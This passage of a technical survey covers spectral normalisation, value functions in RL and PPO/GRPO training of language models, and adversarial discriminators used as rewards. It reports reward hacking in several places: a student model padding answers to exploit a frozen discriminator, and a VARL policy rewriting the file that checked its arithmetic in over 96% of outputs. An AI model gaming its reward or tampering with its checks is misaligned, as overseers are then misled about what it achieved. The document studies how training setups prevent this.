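They then removed the smoothness constraint and kept only SN's effect on the updates. Their method leaves the network alone and divides its gradients by $\rho$, the product of the spectral norms of the chosen layers. Adam cancels most changes in gradient size, but not those that are comparable to $\varepsilon$, the small constant in its denominator. If $m$ and $v$ are Adam's running averages of the gradient and its square, and $\rho$ changes slowly, the step becomes

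$$\eta\,\frac{m/\rho}{\sqrt{v}/\rho+\varepsilon} = \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\rho\,\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, if a weight has a steady gradient of 0.001, raising $\rho$ from 1 to 50 shrinks its step from $0.91\eta$ to $0.17\eta$. If the gradient is 0.1, the step falls only from $0.999\eta$ to $0.95\eta$. Weights with small gradients therefore take smaller steps as the spectral norms grow during training. This change recovered the performance of SN on the simplified games. It even worked when it used the norms of all the hidden layers, although networks with SN on all those layers failed to train.

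A later thesis, *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023), applied this interpretation to GANs and found that SN interacts with optimiser settings there too. Some of SN's benefit for discriminators may therefore also come from better step sizes.

DQN and C51 choose from a short list of actions, so their policies never use the slope of $Q$. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization*, studied agents whose policies do use it. They replaced the agents' small value and policy networks with stacks of transformer feed-forward blocks, with layer normalisation and residual connections but no attention. Without SN, the larger networks often failed. The table gives scores for one agent on simulated control tasks, where the maximum is 1,000.

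| Task | Small network | Larger network | Larger network with SN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | 967 | 107 | 975 |
| Walk | 477 | 6 | 740 |
| Balance a pole, sparse reward | 1,000 | 11 | 1,000 |
| Stand on one leg | 404 | 3 | 797 |
| Reach a target | 756 | 77 | 802 |

Overfitting is unlikely to explain why larger networks failed. On one task where a larger network failed, its value loss rose even on the stored experience it trained on, while the policy's gradients grew and spiked. Bjorck and colleagues attribute the failure to the gradient that passes through the value function. Their results fit that explanation, but they applied spectral normalisation (SN) to both the policy and value networks and did not test its effect on step size separately.

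Limiting the slope also has little effect on some kinds of policy instability. *POISE* (2026) measures how abruptly a policy's actions change. On a pendulum task, the best result with a penalty on $\|\nabla_a Q\|^2$ was 1.93, compared with 0.27 for a penalty that accounts for curvature. SN on one layer lowered the measure by at most 36% on any task. One reason may be that the best action depends on where $Q$ peaks, and halving every value makes $Q$ less steep without moving the peak.

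### From spectral norms to unit-length weights

Later work on control tasks has focused on step size. If a normalisation layer follows a linear layer, multiplying the weights by $c$ leaves the output unchanged and divides the gradient by $c$. *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization* (2025) points out that weight growth during training therefore lowers the effective learning rate without a planned schedule. With plain gradient descent, doubling the weights halves the step, so the step is a quarter as large relative to the weights.

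Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prevent this growth in a network called SimbaV2. After every update, they rescale each weight vector to length 1. They also rescale the features to length 1 after each block, and replace the residual connection with a weighted average of the block's input $h$ and output $\tilde h$:

$$h \leftarrow \text{norm}\big((1-\alpha)\odot h + \alpha\odot\tilde h\big)$$

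The learned weights $\alpha$ start at $1/(L+1)$ for $L$ blocks, so each block makes a small change at first. On a hard set of humanoid-robot tasks, SimbaV2 kept improving as its value function grew from 0.3 million to 17.8 million parameters, while its predecessor, which used layer normalisation, stopped improving. Across 57 tasks, SimbaV2's average normalised score was 0.892, compared with 0.780 for its predecessor.

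Part of that gain came from other changes. SimbaV2 predicts a distribution over future rewards instead of a single number, and going back to the squared-error loss lowered the score to 0.846. However, the full SimbaV2 benefited from more updates per step of experience, while a version with the new loss and reward scaling but no unit-length constraints did not.

Unit-length weights constrain the Lipschitz constant only loosely. A matrix made of 512 unit vectors can have a spectral norm as high as $\sqrt{512}$, about 22.6, if the vectors all point the same way. Rescaling features to unit length is also steep near zero, as in cosine attention. The method does control the size of each update relative to the weights. *XQC* (2025) gets a constant effective learning rate in a similar way, by combining batch normalisation with unit-length weights.

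This is consistent with Gogianu and colleagues' result, in which shrinking steps helped, because both remedies replace an accidental step-size schedule with a better one. SimbaV2 holds the effective rate steady and then lowers the learning rate deliberately. Without that decay, its score fell to 0.863.

Which normalisation method is used may matter less than using one at all. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies agents that learn corrections to an existing policy. On a robotic peg-insertion task, a value function without normalisation failed almost entirely. Layer normalisation and hyperspherical normalisation both worked well, with little difference between them.

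### TQL and attention entropy

None of these value functions uses self-attention. In *TQL*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) asked why value functions with self-attention get worse as they grow. They trained on recorded data for 25 robot-arm tasks from the OGBench benchmark, which involve moving cubes, handling several objects or solving button puzzles.

Their transformer treats every number in the state and action as a token. A learned summary token collects information through two layers of full self-attention, and small output networks turn that summary into estimates of $Q$. Widening the tokens from 128 to 1,024 numbers increased the model from 0.4 million to 26 million parameters, and the plain transformer's average success rate on five two-cube tasks fell from 46% to 6%.

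In the larger networks, $Q$ jumped suddenly between similar inputs, and attention entropy was close to zero. Across the benchmark, entropy fell least in the two sets of button puzzles, which were also the tasks where the plain transformer improved slightly with size.

TQL (Transformer Q-Learning) adds two terms to the Q-learning loss. Let $H^\ell$ be the average attention entropy in layer $\ell$, $\bar H$ a target for it and $\alpha^\ell$ a positive learned coefficient:

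$$\mathcal{L}_{attn}(\phi) = -\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\alpha^\ell H^\ell, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{temp}(\alpha) = \frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\alpha^\ell\big(H^\ell-\bar H\big)$$

At each update, the algorithm

1. computes the Q-learning loss and the attention entropy of every layer;
2. changes the network's weights to lower $\mathcal{L}_Q + \mathcal{L}_{attn}$, which rewards higher entropy in proportion to $\alpha^\ell$;
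3. changes each $\alpha^\ell$ to lower $\mathcal{L}_{temp}$, which raises $\alpha^\ell$ if entropy is below the target and lowers it if entropy is above.

For the two-cube tasks, the target entropy was 3.0 in the first layer and 2.5 in the last. A token that attended equally to about 20 others would have an entropy of 3.0. When entropy is below the target, $\alpha^\ell$ grows until the loss spreads attention out. When entropy is above the target, $\alpha^\ell$ shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative, so the loss never pushes entropy down. The summary token has its own coefficient in each layer.

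With these terms, performance improved by 43% from the smallest to the largest model, while the competing methods got 10.6% worse on average. The largest TQL model succeeded in 40% of attempts across the 25 tasks, compared with 34% for the best earlier method. Removing only the entropy loss from the TQL model caused a large drop in performance on the two-cube tasks. A fixed entropy bonus, or one coefficient shared by all layers and tokens, recovered only part of that drop.

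Dong, Hung and colleagues also tried stabilisers from supervised learning, including QK-normalisation and σReparam, the variant of SN with a learned multiplier. Both gave higher entropy and success rates than the plain transformer, but they were less consistent than TQL and generally did worse, and attention still collapsed in some layers.

This is the closest test of the Lipschitz remedies on a transformer value function, but σReparam does not bound the slope. The comparison also leaves out SN with fixed norms, L2 attention and gradient penalties. Entropy and smoothness rose together in TQL, which had more even attention and value surfaces that looked much smoother. Collapsed attention can be very steep at a few inputs, which would make the value surface jagged, so raising entropy could work by removing those steep places. A run that penalised $\|\nabla_a Q\|^2$ while leaving entropy free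 would help to separate the two effects.

The learning rate may have contributed too. Every TQL model used a critic learning rate of 0.0001 except the largest, whose rate was tuned separately. If the plain transformer did not get the same tuning, some of its decline could be like that of GAT-B, which diverged at a learning rate that suited a narrower network. Q-Transformer, a competing transformer in the same experiments, was unstable unless its learning rate was unusually low, and its attention collapsed without QK-normalisation.

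### Why PPO's value function fails on long reasoning

Language models commonly train with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses a value function $V(s_t)$ to predict the final reward from the text so far. PPO compares what happens after each token with that prediction. The resulting advantage estimate determines whether the token becomes more or less likely:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

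The last token has no next state, so its $V(s_{t+1})$ is zero. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on predictions at later tokens instead of the actual reward. PPO never differentiates through $V$ to update the policy, so a steep value function cannot pass a huge gradient to the policy as a steep discriminator can, although errors in $V$ still distort the advantages.

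*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) traced PPO's failure on long mathematical reasoning to two such errors. The first came from starting the value function as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score complete responses, so it tends to give unfinished ones low scores. The value function's predictions therefore rose as the response got longer, even if the chance of success hadn't changed. This made the advantages of early tokens too high, so the policy learned to write shorter responses and solved fewer problems.

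The second error came from the value function's training target, $\hat A_t + V(s_t)$. With the usual $\lambda = 0.95$, a reward at the end has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, in the target for a token 100 places earlier. At 1,000 places, the weight is about $5 \times 10^{-23}$, so the targets for early tokens depend almost entirely on later predictions.

Their remedy first trains the value function on responses from a fixed policy. It then sets $\lambda = 1$ for the value function's targets, which removes bootstrapping and makes each target the actual final reward, while the policy can keep $\lambda = 0.95$. The score on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 5.6 to 49.0. *VAPO* (2025) adopted both changes, neither of which limits the value function's slope.

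### When the value function is too flat

Training a value function on the final reward avoids bootstrapping, but its predictions can then vary too little within a response. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) estimated the true value at many points in a response by having the policy finish it several times from each point and counting the successes. The true value often changed sharply from one reasoning step to the next, while PPO's predictions stayed nearly flat.

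They attribute this partly to using the same final reward $R$ as the target at every token. If $v_t$ is the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar v$ is the average over all $T$ tokens, the loss for one response splits into two parts:

$$\frac1T\sum_t (v_t-R)^2 = (\bar v-R)^2 + \frac1T\sum_t(v_t-\bar v)^2$$

For predictions of 0.2 and 0.8 and a reward of 1, the loss is 0.34, of which 0.09 comes from the difference between the predictions. Two predictions of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.25. Over enough responses, the squared error is still lowest at the true values, so this doesn't make a flat value function optimal. But the extra loss from differing predictions may slow learning when data are limited, especially since neighbouring tokens share nearly all their text and push the weights in similar directions.

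Li, Yan and colleagues therefore trained the value function on only three well-separated points per response. Its prediction error fell by 36% at 30% of the way through the response, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%, and the policy improved for models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. A tight Lipschitz constraint would probably undermine this remedy, because a single wrong token can sharply reduce the chance of success, and an accurate value function's prediction must drop just as sharply.

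### Training without a value function

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) avoids all these problems by removing the value function. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. The drawback is that every token in a response gets the same credit.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared the two methods in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They describe each method's gradient by its noise $\nu$ and by $c$, the cosine of the angle between its average direction and the true one. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine is approximately

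$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

A larger batch reduces the effect of noise but cannot correct a biased average direction. Suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, and GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With a batch of 16 responses, PPO's expected cosine is 0.30 and GRPO's is 0.13. With 4,096 responses, PPO's is 0.79 and GRPO's is 0.90.

The training results followed this pattern. On mathematics problems, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16, while GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with batches of 1,024 and 4,096. GRPO overtook PPO only when PPO relied heavily on bootstrapping. For agents doing long tasks in a computer terminal, PPO with batches of 128 matched GRPO with batches of 512 using about a quarter of the computing time. With batches of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO using 18–29% less computing time.

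Wei and colleagues gave these value functions advantages that ordinary ones lack by training them before the policy started learning and showing them information hidden from the policy, such as the reference answer. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) also reports that methods with a value function learn more from each sample than methods without one. In its experiments on mathematical reasoning, a generative value function eventually did better than the usual kind, which outputs a single number directly.

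## What keeps a discriminator stable when its score is the policy's reward?

For language models, the best-supported way to keep the discriminator stable is to keep training it on the policy's latest outputs. Mixing in older outputs and preventing the discriminator from becoming too strong for the policy also seem to help. The main language-model methods stabilise the discriminator without limiting its slope. In simulated robot control, gradient penalties and spectral normalisation (SN) help, but ordinary regularisers work almost as well. The case for limiting the slope is weaker for text, because no gradient flows from the score back through the generated words.

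### Learning from demonstrations

Adversarial imitation learning applies the GAN game to behaviour. An expert supplies recorded demonstrations, such as the movements of a walking robot, and the discriminator learns to tell the expert's actions from the policy's. If $D(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that the expert took action $a$ in state $s$, the policy's reward in the original version is

$$r(s,a) = -\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)$$

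An action that the discriminator rates 50% likely to be the expert's gets a reward of 0.69, and one rated 90% likely gets 2.3. The policy learns to maximise this reward by ordinary reinforcement learning while the discriminator keeps training.

*Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) studies a version that also trains a value function $Q$ and reuses stored experience. The policy is trained with the gradient of $Q$, and the reward enters only as a number in $Q$'s training target. A steep discriminator can still destabilise training, because $Q$ adds up rewards over many steps.

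Suppose the reward has Lipschitz constant $L_r$, and two nearby state–action pairs lead, one step later, to pairs at most $C$ times as far apart. Then

$$\text{Lip}(Q) \le L_r\sum_{t\ge 0}(\gamma C)^t$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and $C = 1$, the sum is 100. With $C = 1.1$ it diverges, and the first 100 steps alone contribute about 57,000. Blondé and colleagues analysed this kind of growth, which they call "compounding variations", and showed that $Q$'s variations can explode if the reward's variations are unbounded.

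One set of experiments used a gradient penalty like WGAN-GP's on a discriminator whose score was the policy's reward. The method learned nothing unless the reward was Lipschitz around the sampled points, and the gradient penalty beat the other regularisers tested. Agents also did better when the discriminator satisfied the Lipschitz constraint more consistently.

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, reached a milder conclusion from a much larger study. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks. Each agent used a random combination of settings, including one of several discriminator regularisers, so the comparison did not depend on one set of choices. For each regulariser, they reported roughly the expected performance of the best of 13 random combinations.

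SN did best overall. Gradient penalties, dropout (switching off random units during training) and weight decay were about equal, and only slightly worse than SN. On the four easiest tasks, all of which Blondé and colleagues had also used, agents did very well with no regulariser at all. Regularisation mattered more on the harder tasks, especially the two with human demonstrations, where the best method was a change to the classification loss that does not limit the discriminator's slope.

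The learning rate explains part of the disagreement. Without a regulariser, the discriminator worked best at a learning rate of 0.000001, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. With SN or a gradient penalty, the learning rate mattered much less. Some of the apparent benefit of Lipschitz control may therefore be protection against too high a learning rate. Orsini and colleagues also point out that the earlier study used a single configuration, in which a regulariser could be essential even if it isn't in general.

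Blondé and colleagues replied that dropout and weight decay also make a network smoother, though less directly. That may be why these regularisers perform nearly as well as SN, but it does not explain the runs that succeeded without any regulariser. A discriminator trained with tiny steps might also stay fairly flat, and measuring its slope would test this.

Neither study tested self-attention. Orsini and colleagues used small feed-forward discriminators, and a single hidden layer gave the best results on every task.

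### GAD: a discriminator for chat answers

When the policy is a language model, the discriminator is one too, so it contains attention layers. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small student models to imitate GPT-5-Chat using its answers, without access to its internal probabilities. In their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), the student is the generator. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student, with an extra layer that turns the last token's final vector into a score.

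Training works as follows:

1. In a warm-up lasting one pass through the data, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers. The discriminator meanwhile learns to score each teacher answer above the student's answer to the same prompt.
2. For each prompt $x$, the student then writes eight answers $y_1, \dots, y_8$, and the discriminator gives each one a reward $r_i = D(x, y_i)$.
3. GRPO converts the rewards into advantages and makes answers with positive advantages more likely:

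$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

4. The discriminator trains on the same answers. If $y_T$ is the teacher's answer and $s$ the sigmoid function, it minimises the average of

$$-\log s\big(D(x,y_T) - D(x,y_i)\big)$$

5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for two more passes through the data.

The loss in step 4 is the relativistic loss that R3GAN uses for images, except that each pair shares a prompt. It also did better here than the classic GAN loss. GPT-4o graded the students' answers to 500 held-out chat prompts against its own, with a score of 50 meaning equally good. A student with 3 billion parameters scored 48.9 with the relativistic loss and 47.9 with the classic one. The largest student, with 14 billion parameters, scored 52.1, compared with 50.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers and 51.7 for the teacher.

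To test whether the discriminator must keep learning, Ye and colleagues trained one on the answers of a fixed student and then froze it. A student trained against this frozen discriminator began to exploit it after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's answers to the test prompts averaged 329. They saw no reward hacking when the discriminator kept training.

This fits how the two setups handle discriminator errors. If a frozen discriminator scores long answers too highly, the student can keep raising its score by making its answers longer. If the discriminator is still training, those long answers soon appear in its batches labelled as student answers, and their scores fall.

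Ye and colleagues describe GAD as stable for thousands of steps, but a full run has about 2,400 steps, of which roughly 1,600 are adversarial. Length was not fully controlled either. The largest student's answers grew from an average of 322 tokens before training to 439 after GAD, and the team chose checkpoints partly by whether the length was acceptable. There is strong evidence that updating the discriminator prevents the extreme failure, but not that a student can train against such a discriminator indefinitely.

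The balance between the student and the discriminator also mattered. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from ordinary fine-tuning, whereas full GAD reached 50.8. Using a larger, 7-billion-parameter discriminator with the 3-billion-parameter student lowered the score from 48.9 to 47.8.

GAD uses no gradient penalty or spectral normalisation. Besides the warm-up, its safeguards are a low learning rate and a weak KL penalty, which discourages the student's output probabilities from drifting away from a reference model's.

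### Remembering old mistakes

GAD's discriminator trains only on the student's latest answers. If the student stops making some mistake for a while, the discriminator no longer trains on examples of it and may later reward it again. To prevent this, *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons between teacher and student answers and draws half of each discriminator batch from it. The student still trains only on its newest answers. The batch size is unchanged, so the discriminator does no extra training.

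They measured how often the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above a fresh student answer over 748 updates in one pair of runs.

| Discriminator accuracy | GAD | With the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.894 | 0.903 |
| Standard deviation over time | 0.087 | 0.068 |
| Minimum | 0.414 | 0.461 |
| Times below chance (0.5) | 6 | 1 |

The pool also improved the students. It beat plain GAD in all 24 comparisons, which covered two student models, three judge models and four sets of prompts. The average gain for each student-judge pair was between 1.0 and 2.0 points. The 24 results are not independent, because they share prompts and trained models. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence, because each discriminator faced a different student and a steadier student could have produced the same pattern.

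The theory behind the method shows what the pool does to the reward. For a given prompt, let $\tau(y)$ be the probability that the teacher writes answer $y$, and $q(y)$ the probability of $y$ among the student answers on which the discriminator trains. The optimal score is

$$D^*(y) = \log\frac{\tau(y)}{q(y)} + \text{constant}$$

With fresh answers only, $q$ is the current student's distribution, and an answer's score grows without limit as the student stops writing it. With the pool, $q(y)$ is at least half the answer's frequency in the pool, so the score stays bounded as long as the pool contains that answer. The pool therefore limits how extreme some scores can get, but not how fast the score changes between similar answers.

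Ma and colleagues list no gradient penalty or spectral normalisation among their training settings. They do use gradient clipping, which caps the gradient with respect to a model's weights. This limits the update but doesn't limit how steeply the score changes with the discriminator's input.

### VARL's stabilisers

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combined a discriminator with an automatic check of correctness, such as whether a program passes its tests. In their method, VARL, the reward is the product of the two:

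$$r(x,y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ passes the check}]\;D(\phi(y),x)$$

Here $D$ is the estimated probability that the output comes from the demonstrations, which are mostly human-written. The function $\phi$ determines the discriminator's input, which for stories is a short description of plot, style and tone written by another language model.

VARL uses several measures to keep training stable:

- **Warm-up.** The discriminator trains alone for 20 steps before the policy starts to learn.
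- **Replay.** Half of the policy outputs that the discriminator trains on come from a buffer of recent outputs, and half from a random sample of all the outputs so far. Both contain only outputs that pass the check.
- **An accuracy threshold.** The discriminator updates only when its accuracy on the latest outputs is below 80%.

The threshold addresses a weakness of using a probability as the reward. If the discriminator becomes nearly perfect, raw scores of −10 and −9 give rewards of 0.00005 and 0.00012, and the policy learns almost nothing from the difference. This is another form of the vanishing gradient in the original GAN loss. GAD avoids it by using the raw score and dividing by the standard deviation. Its discriminator was about 89% accurate in the runs above and still produced a useful reward, so the 80% threshold is probably not a general requirement.

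VARL's clearest stability result comes from a test in which the policy could cheat by rewriting the file that checked its arithmetic. Training on the check alone led to cheating in over 96% of outputs, even with a KL penalty. With VARL, cheating rose around step 30 and then fell back to about 1%, even though about 10% of the demonstrations also contained cheating. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to associate it with the policy.

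The discriminator's input had a large effect. When it read whole stories instead of short descriptions, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories repeatedly grew longer and shorter during training. A Lipschitz constraint might not prevent this, because a score that changes gradually with length can still reward a story for its length.

Damani and colleagues list no Lipschitz control among their stabilising measures, and they say these measures reduced instability without eliminating it. Their main ablations vary the discriminator's input, the reward formula and the KL penalty, so it is unclear how much warm-up, replay and the accuracy threshold each contributed.

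*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) ties the discriminator to correctness in a different way. The discriminator reads a mathematical solution in slices of about 320 tokens and judges whether each slice is sound. It is rewarded for telling the policy's slices from reference ones, and for judgements that agree with whether the final answer was right. Without the second reward, the discriminator could drift towards approving everything. The policy's reward is the average slice judgement plus a point for a correct final answer. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 54.0% to 61.3% on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

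### No gradient reaches the words

In an image GAN, the generator's gradient contains the factor $\nabla_x f$, the slope of the score with respect to the pixels. Text has no such factor. A language model computes probabilities for the next token and then draws one. A tiny change in its weights changes the probabilities slightly, but the drawn token either stays the same or switches to a different one, so there is nothing to differentiate through. Reinforcement learning uses another formula for the gradient:

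$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The policy update differentiates only the policy's probabilities $\pi_\theta$ and multiplies the result by the reward. Two discriminators that give the same scores to the sampled answers therefore produce the same update, however steeply their scores change between those answers. So the argument that a Lipschitz constraint makes the discriminator's gradient point towards real data does not directly apply here.

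A constraint could still help indirectly, by changing the scores themselves. But it needs a distance between texts, and the natural place to measure one is the discriminator's embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector. An R1 penalty for text would then be

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_E D(E)\|^2\big]$$

where $E$ stacks the embedding vectors of a real answer's tokens. This raises three difficulties.

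The distance between two embedded texts does not match the difference in their meaning well. If all embedding vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, replacing one token moves the text a distance of 1.41. Inserting a word at the start of a 300-token answer shifts every later token by one place, which moves the text about 24. A Lipschitz constraint would therefore allow a harmless insertion to change the score 17 times as much as a replacement that turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

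Rescaling the embeddings can also weaken the penalty. If the discriminator doubles every embedding vector and halves the weights of the linear layer that takes them as input, its scores stay the same but their gradient with respect to the embeddings halves. The embeddings therefore need to be frozen or have a fixed length.

Finally, the gradient describes how the score changes with tiny movements away from a token's vector, but the points between token vectors don't correspond to any text. A version of approximated R1 for text could instead swap words for close synonyms and penalise the change in score. That would measure smoothness between real texts, but someone would have to decide which changes should not affect the score.

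Spectral normalisation (SN) acts on the weights, so it needs no distance between texts. However, a discriminator like GAD's starts from a trained language model, and setting every matrix's norm to 1 would change what that model computes. Improved spectral normalisation (ISN) would fit better, because it holds each matrix at its initial norm and so leaves the starting model intact. Standard self-attention would still have no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible vectors, but this matters less for text, because there are only finitely many answers up to a given length. If different answers have different embeddings, the score has a finite Lipschitz constant over them, although it could be very large.

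### The nearest tests on text

Some earlier text GANs avoided the problem of discrete tokens by generating a continuous code, which a separate decoder turned into words, as *From Unsupervised Machine Translation To Adversarial Text Generation* (2020) explains. The discriminator can then score the codes, and its gradient reaches the generator as in an image GAN. *SALSA-TEXT* (2018) added self-attention and spectral normalisation (SN) to this approach, citing their success in image GANs.

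Blin and Kucharavy (2021), in *Can the Transformer Be Used as a Drop-in Replacement for RNNs*, added transformer layers to an existing text GAN without any Lipschitz control. The original GAN used LSTM layers, an older design that reads text one word at a time. With transformer layers, adversarial training ended in complete mode collapse, and one version produced only empty sentences.

SN may not explain the difference, because the two systems have little in common. Blin and Kucharavy note that *SALSA-TEXT* also removed layer normalisation, used fewer layers and followed its own training schedule. Their own model was failing before the discriminator was involved. After ordinary pretraining, the overlap between its generated sentences was 0.97 on a scale where 1 means no variety, compared with 0.77 for the original. They suggest SN as a next step and do not claim that their results support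 it.

A direct test would be simple to set up with GAD. It would train the same student against three discriminators: one with no Lipschitz control, one with ISN and one with a penalty on frozen embeddings. It would then compare answer length, accuracy swings and final quality over several seeds. Each discriminator would need its own learning rate, given what Orsini and colleagues found.

### GRPO ignores the scale of the reward

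A constraint that shrinks the discriminator's scores may not affect the policy. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves the advantages unchanged.

| Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 1, 2, 10 | −0.83, −0.58, 1.41 |

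The first two rows give the same update, although the rewards in one are ten times larger. A constraint that only scales the scores down therefore has no direct effect on the policy. The relative spacing of the rewards does matter. In the third row, one very high score turns the middle answer from neutral into one that training discourages. A constraint that pulled the score of 10 back towards the others would change the update.

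The same calculation applies to persistent negatives. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the teacher gives one kind of answer 80% of the time and another kind 20% of the time, while the current student does the reverse. If the pool of persistent negatives contains equal numbers of both, it reduces the optimal reward gap between them from 2.77 to 2.01. But when a group has only two reward values, GRPO cancels this change. The pool can affect the policy only when a group has at least three different scores and their relative spacing changes.

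Ma and colleagues checked whether this happens by scoring the same answers with the final discriminators from both methods. After GRPO's normalisation, the two sets of rewards had an average correlation of 0.85, so they differed in more than scale. Two GAD discriminators trained with different random seeds might also disagree somewhat, and comparing them would show how much of the difference comes from the pool.

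Dividing by the standard deviation also undermines the convergence theory for R1, which relies on the generator's steps shrinking to zero near the data. With GRPO, rewards of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 still produce a full-sized update, even if the differences are only noise.

The Dirac-GAN shows the effect. Suppose the generator draws its samples from a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, and the discriminator's score is $\psi x$. For a large group, the average update is

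$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\,\text{sign}(\psi)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The size of the slope $\psi$ has dropped out. However flat R1 makes the discriminator, the generator keeps taking steps of the same length, so it can hover around the data but not settle there unless the learning rate falls. In practice, some versions of GRPO add a small constant to the standard deviation, which damps the update once the scores are nearly equal.

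Limiting the scale can still have an indirect effect through the discriminator's training. In GAD's loss, each pair of answers contributes in proportion to $1 - s(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the teacher's and the student's scores. At a gap of 10 the contribution is 0.00005, so the discriminator learns almost nothing from that pair. If a constraint kept the gap to at most 1, every pair would contribute at least 0.27. The discriminator would then continue to learn from easy pairs, which could change how it ranks the student's answers.

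VARL is an exception to the scaling argument because it does not divide by the standard deviation. Shrinking its rewards tenfold makes the policy's gradient ten times smaller, although Adam would cancel most of that change.

### Image models can use the slope of the reward

Image models that train on a discriminator's score can also use its gradient. Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, did this to improve flow models, which turn noise into an image through a series of small steps. They first trained a discriminator, made of a linear layer on top of the frozen image encoder DINOv2, to separate real images from the flow model's. They then froze the whole discriminator and used its raw score $r$ as the reward. They passed the reward's gradient with respect to the final image back through the generation steps to work out how the model should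 change them.

Training also includes a KL penalty with weight $1/\lambda$, which keeps the new model close to the original one, $p_{base}$. The best possible result is

$$p^*(x) \propto p_{base}(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}$$

A perfect discriminator's raw score is $\log(p_{data}(x)/p_{base}(x))$, so $\lambda = 1$ would reproduce the data distribution exactly. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on the reward and on its errors. If the discriminator scores one kind of image 0.5 too high, the model makes it 1.6 times too common at $\lambda = 1$ and about 150 times too common at $\lambda = 10$, before normalisation.

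The effect of R1 depended on $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 10$ without R1, the model collapsed onto a few kinds of high-scoring image. A small R1 penalty prevented the collapse and gave better images than $\lambda = 1$ without R1. But at $\lambda = 1$, adding R1 made the results worse.

One possible explanation is that R1 mainly shrinks the reward. The reward's scale matters here, unlike in GRPO, because halving $r$ has the same effect on $p^*$ as halving $\lambda$. Shrinking the reward would therefore help when $\lambda$ is too large and hurt when $\lambda$ is at or below its best value. R1 could also help by removing sharp peaks that the model would otherwise exploit. Rescaling the penalised and unpenalised rewards to the same spread before training would distinguish between the two explanations.

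The approach worked well overall. For one flow model, SiT, FID fell from 9.38 to 2.62 without the guidance techniques that such models usually need. A frozen discriminator can therefore be a usable reward, even though GAD's failed after about 300 steps. The KL penalty may have helped by limiting how far the model can move, and the frozen image features by limiting what the discriminator can respond to. High accuracy is evidently not enough to make a discriminator a good reward, since one trained from scratch classified 95% of held-out images correctly but gave the worst results of the four designs tested.

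Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AdvDMD*, trained few-step image models using a discriminator's score both as a GRPO reward and in an ordinary GAN loss. The discriminator keeps training alongside the generator. GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation as usual, while the gradient of the GAN loss reaches the generator through the image. They found the early rewards unstable, so they postponed most of the GRPO updates and trained mostly with the other losses at first. In a system like this, limiting the discriminator's slope would directly affect the GAN loss, but it would change the normalised GRPO reward only if it changed the relative spacing of the scores.

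## Would a Lipschitz-constrained reward model be harder to exploit?

A Lipschitz constraint would probably make a reward model harder to exploit through small changes to an answer. It would do little about answers that are unlike anything in the training data, or about biases that build up gradually, such as a preference for length. There appears to be no published test of spectral normalisation or input-gradient penalties on a language reward model, so the case for them is inferred from theory and from work on image discriminators. The closest experiment trained reward models to withstand small shifts in their token embeddings, and the gains were modest. Several other remedies have better evidence.

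### From human preferences to a fixed reward

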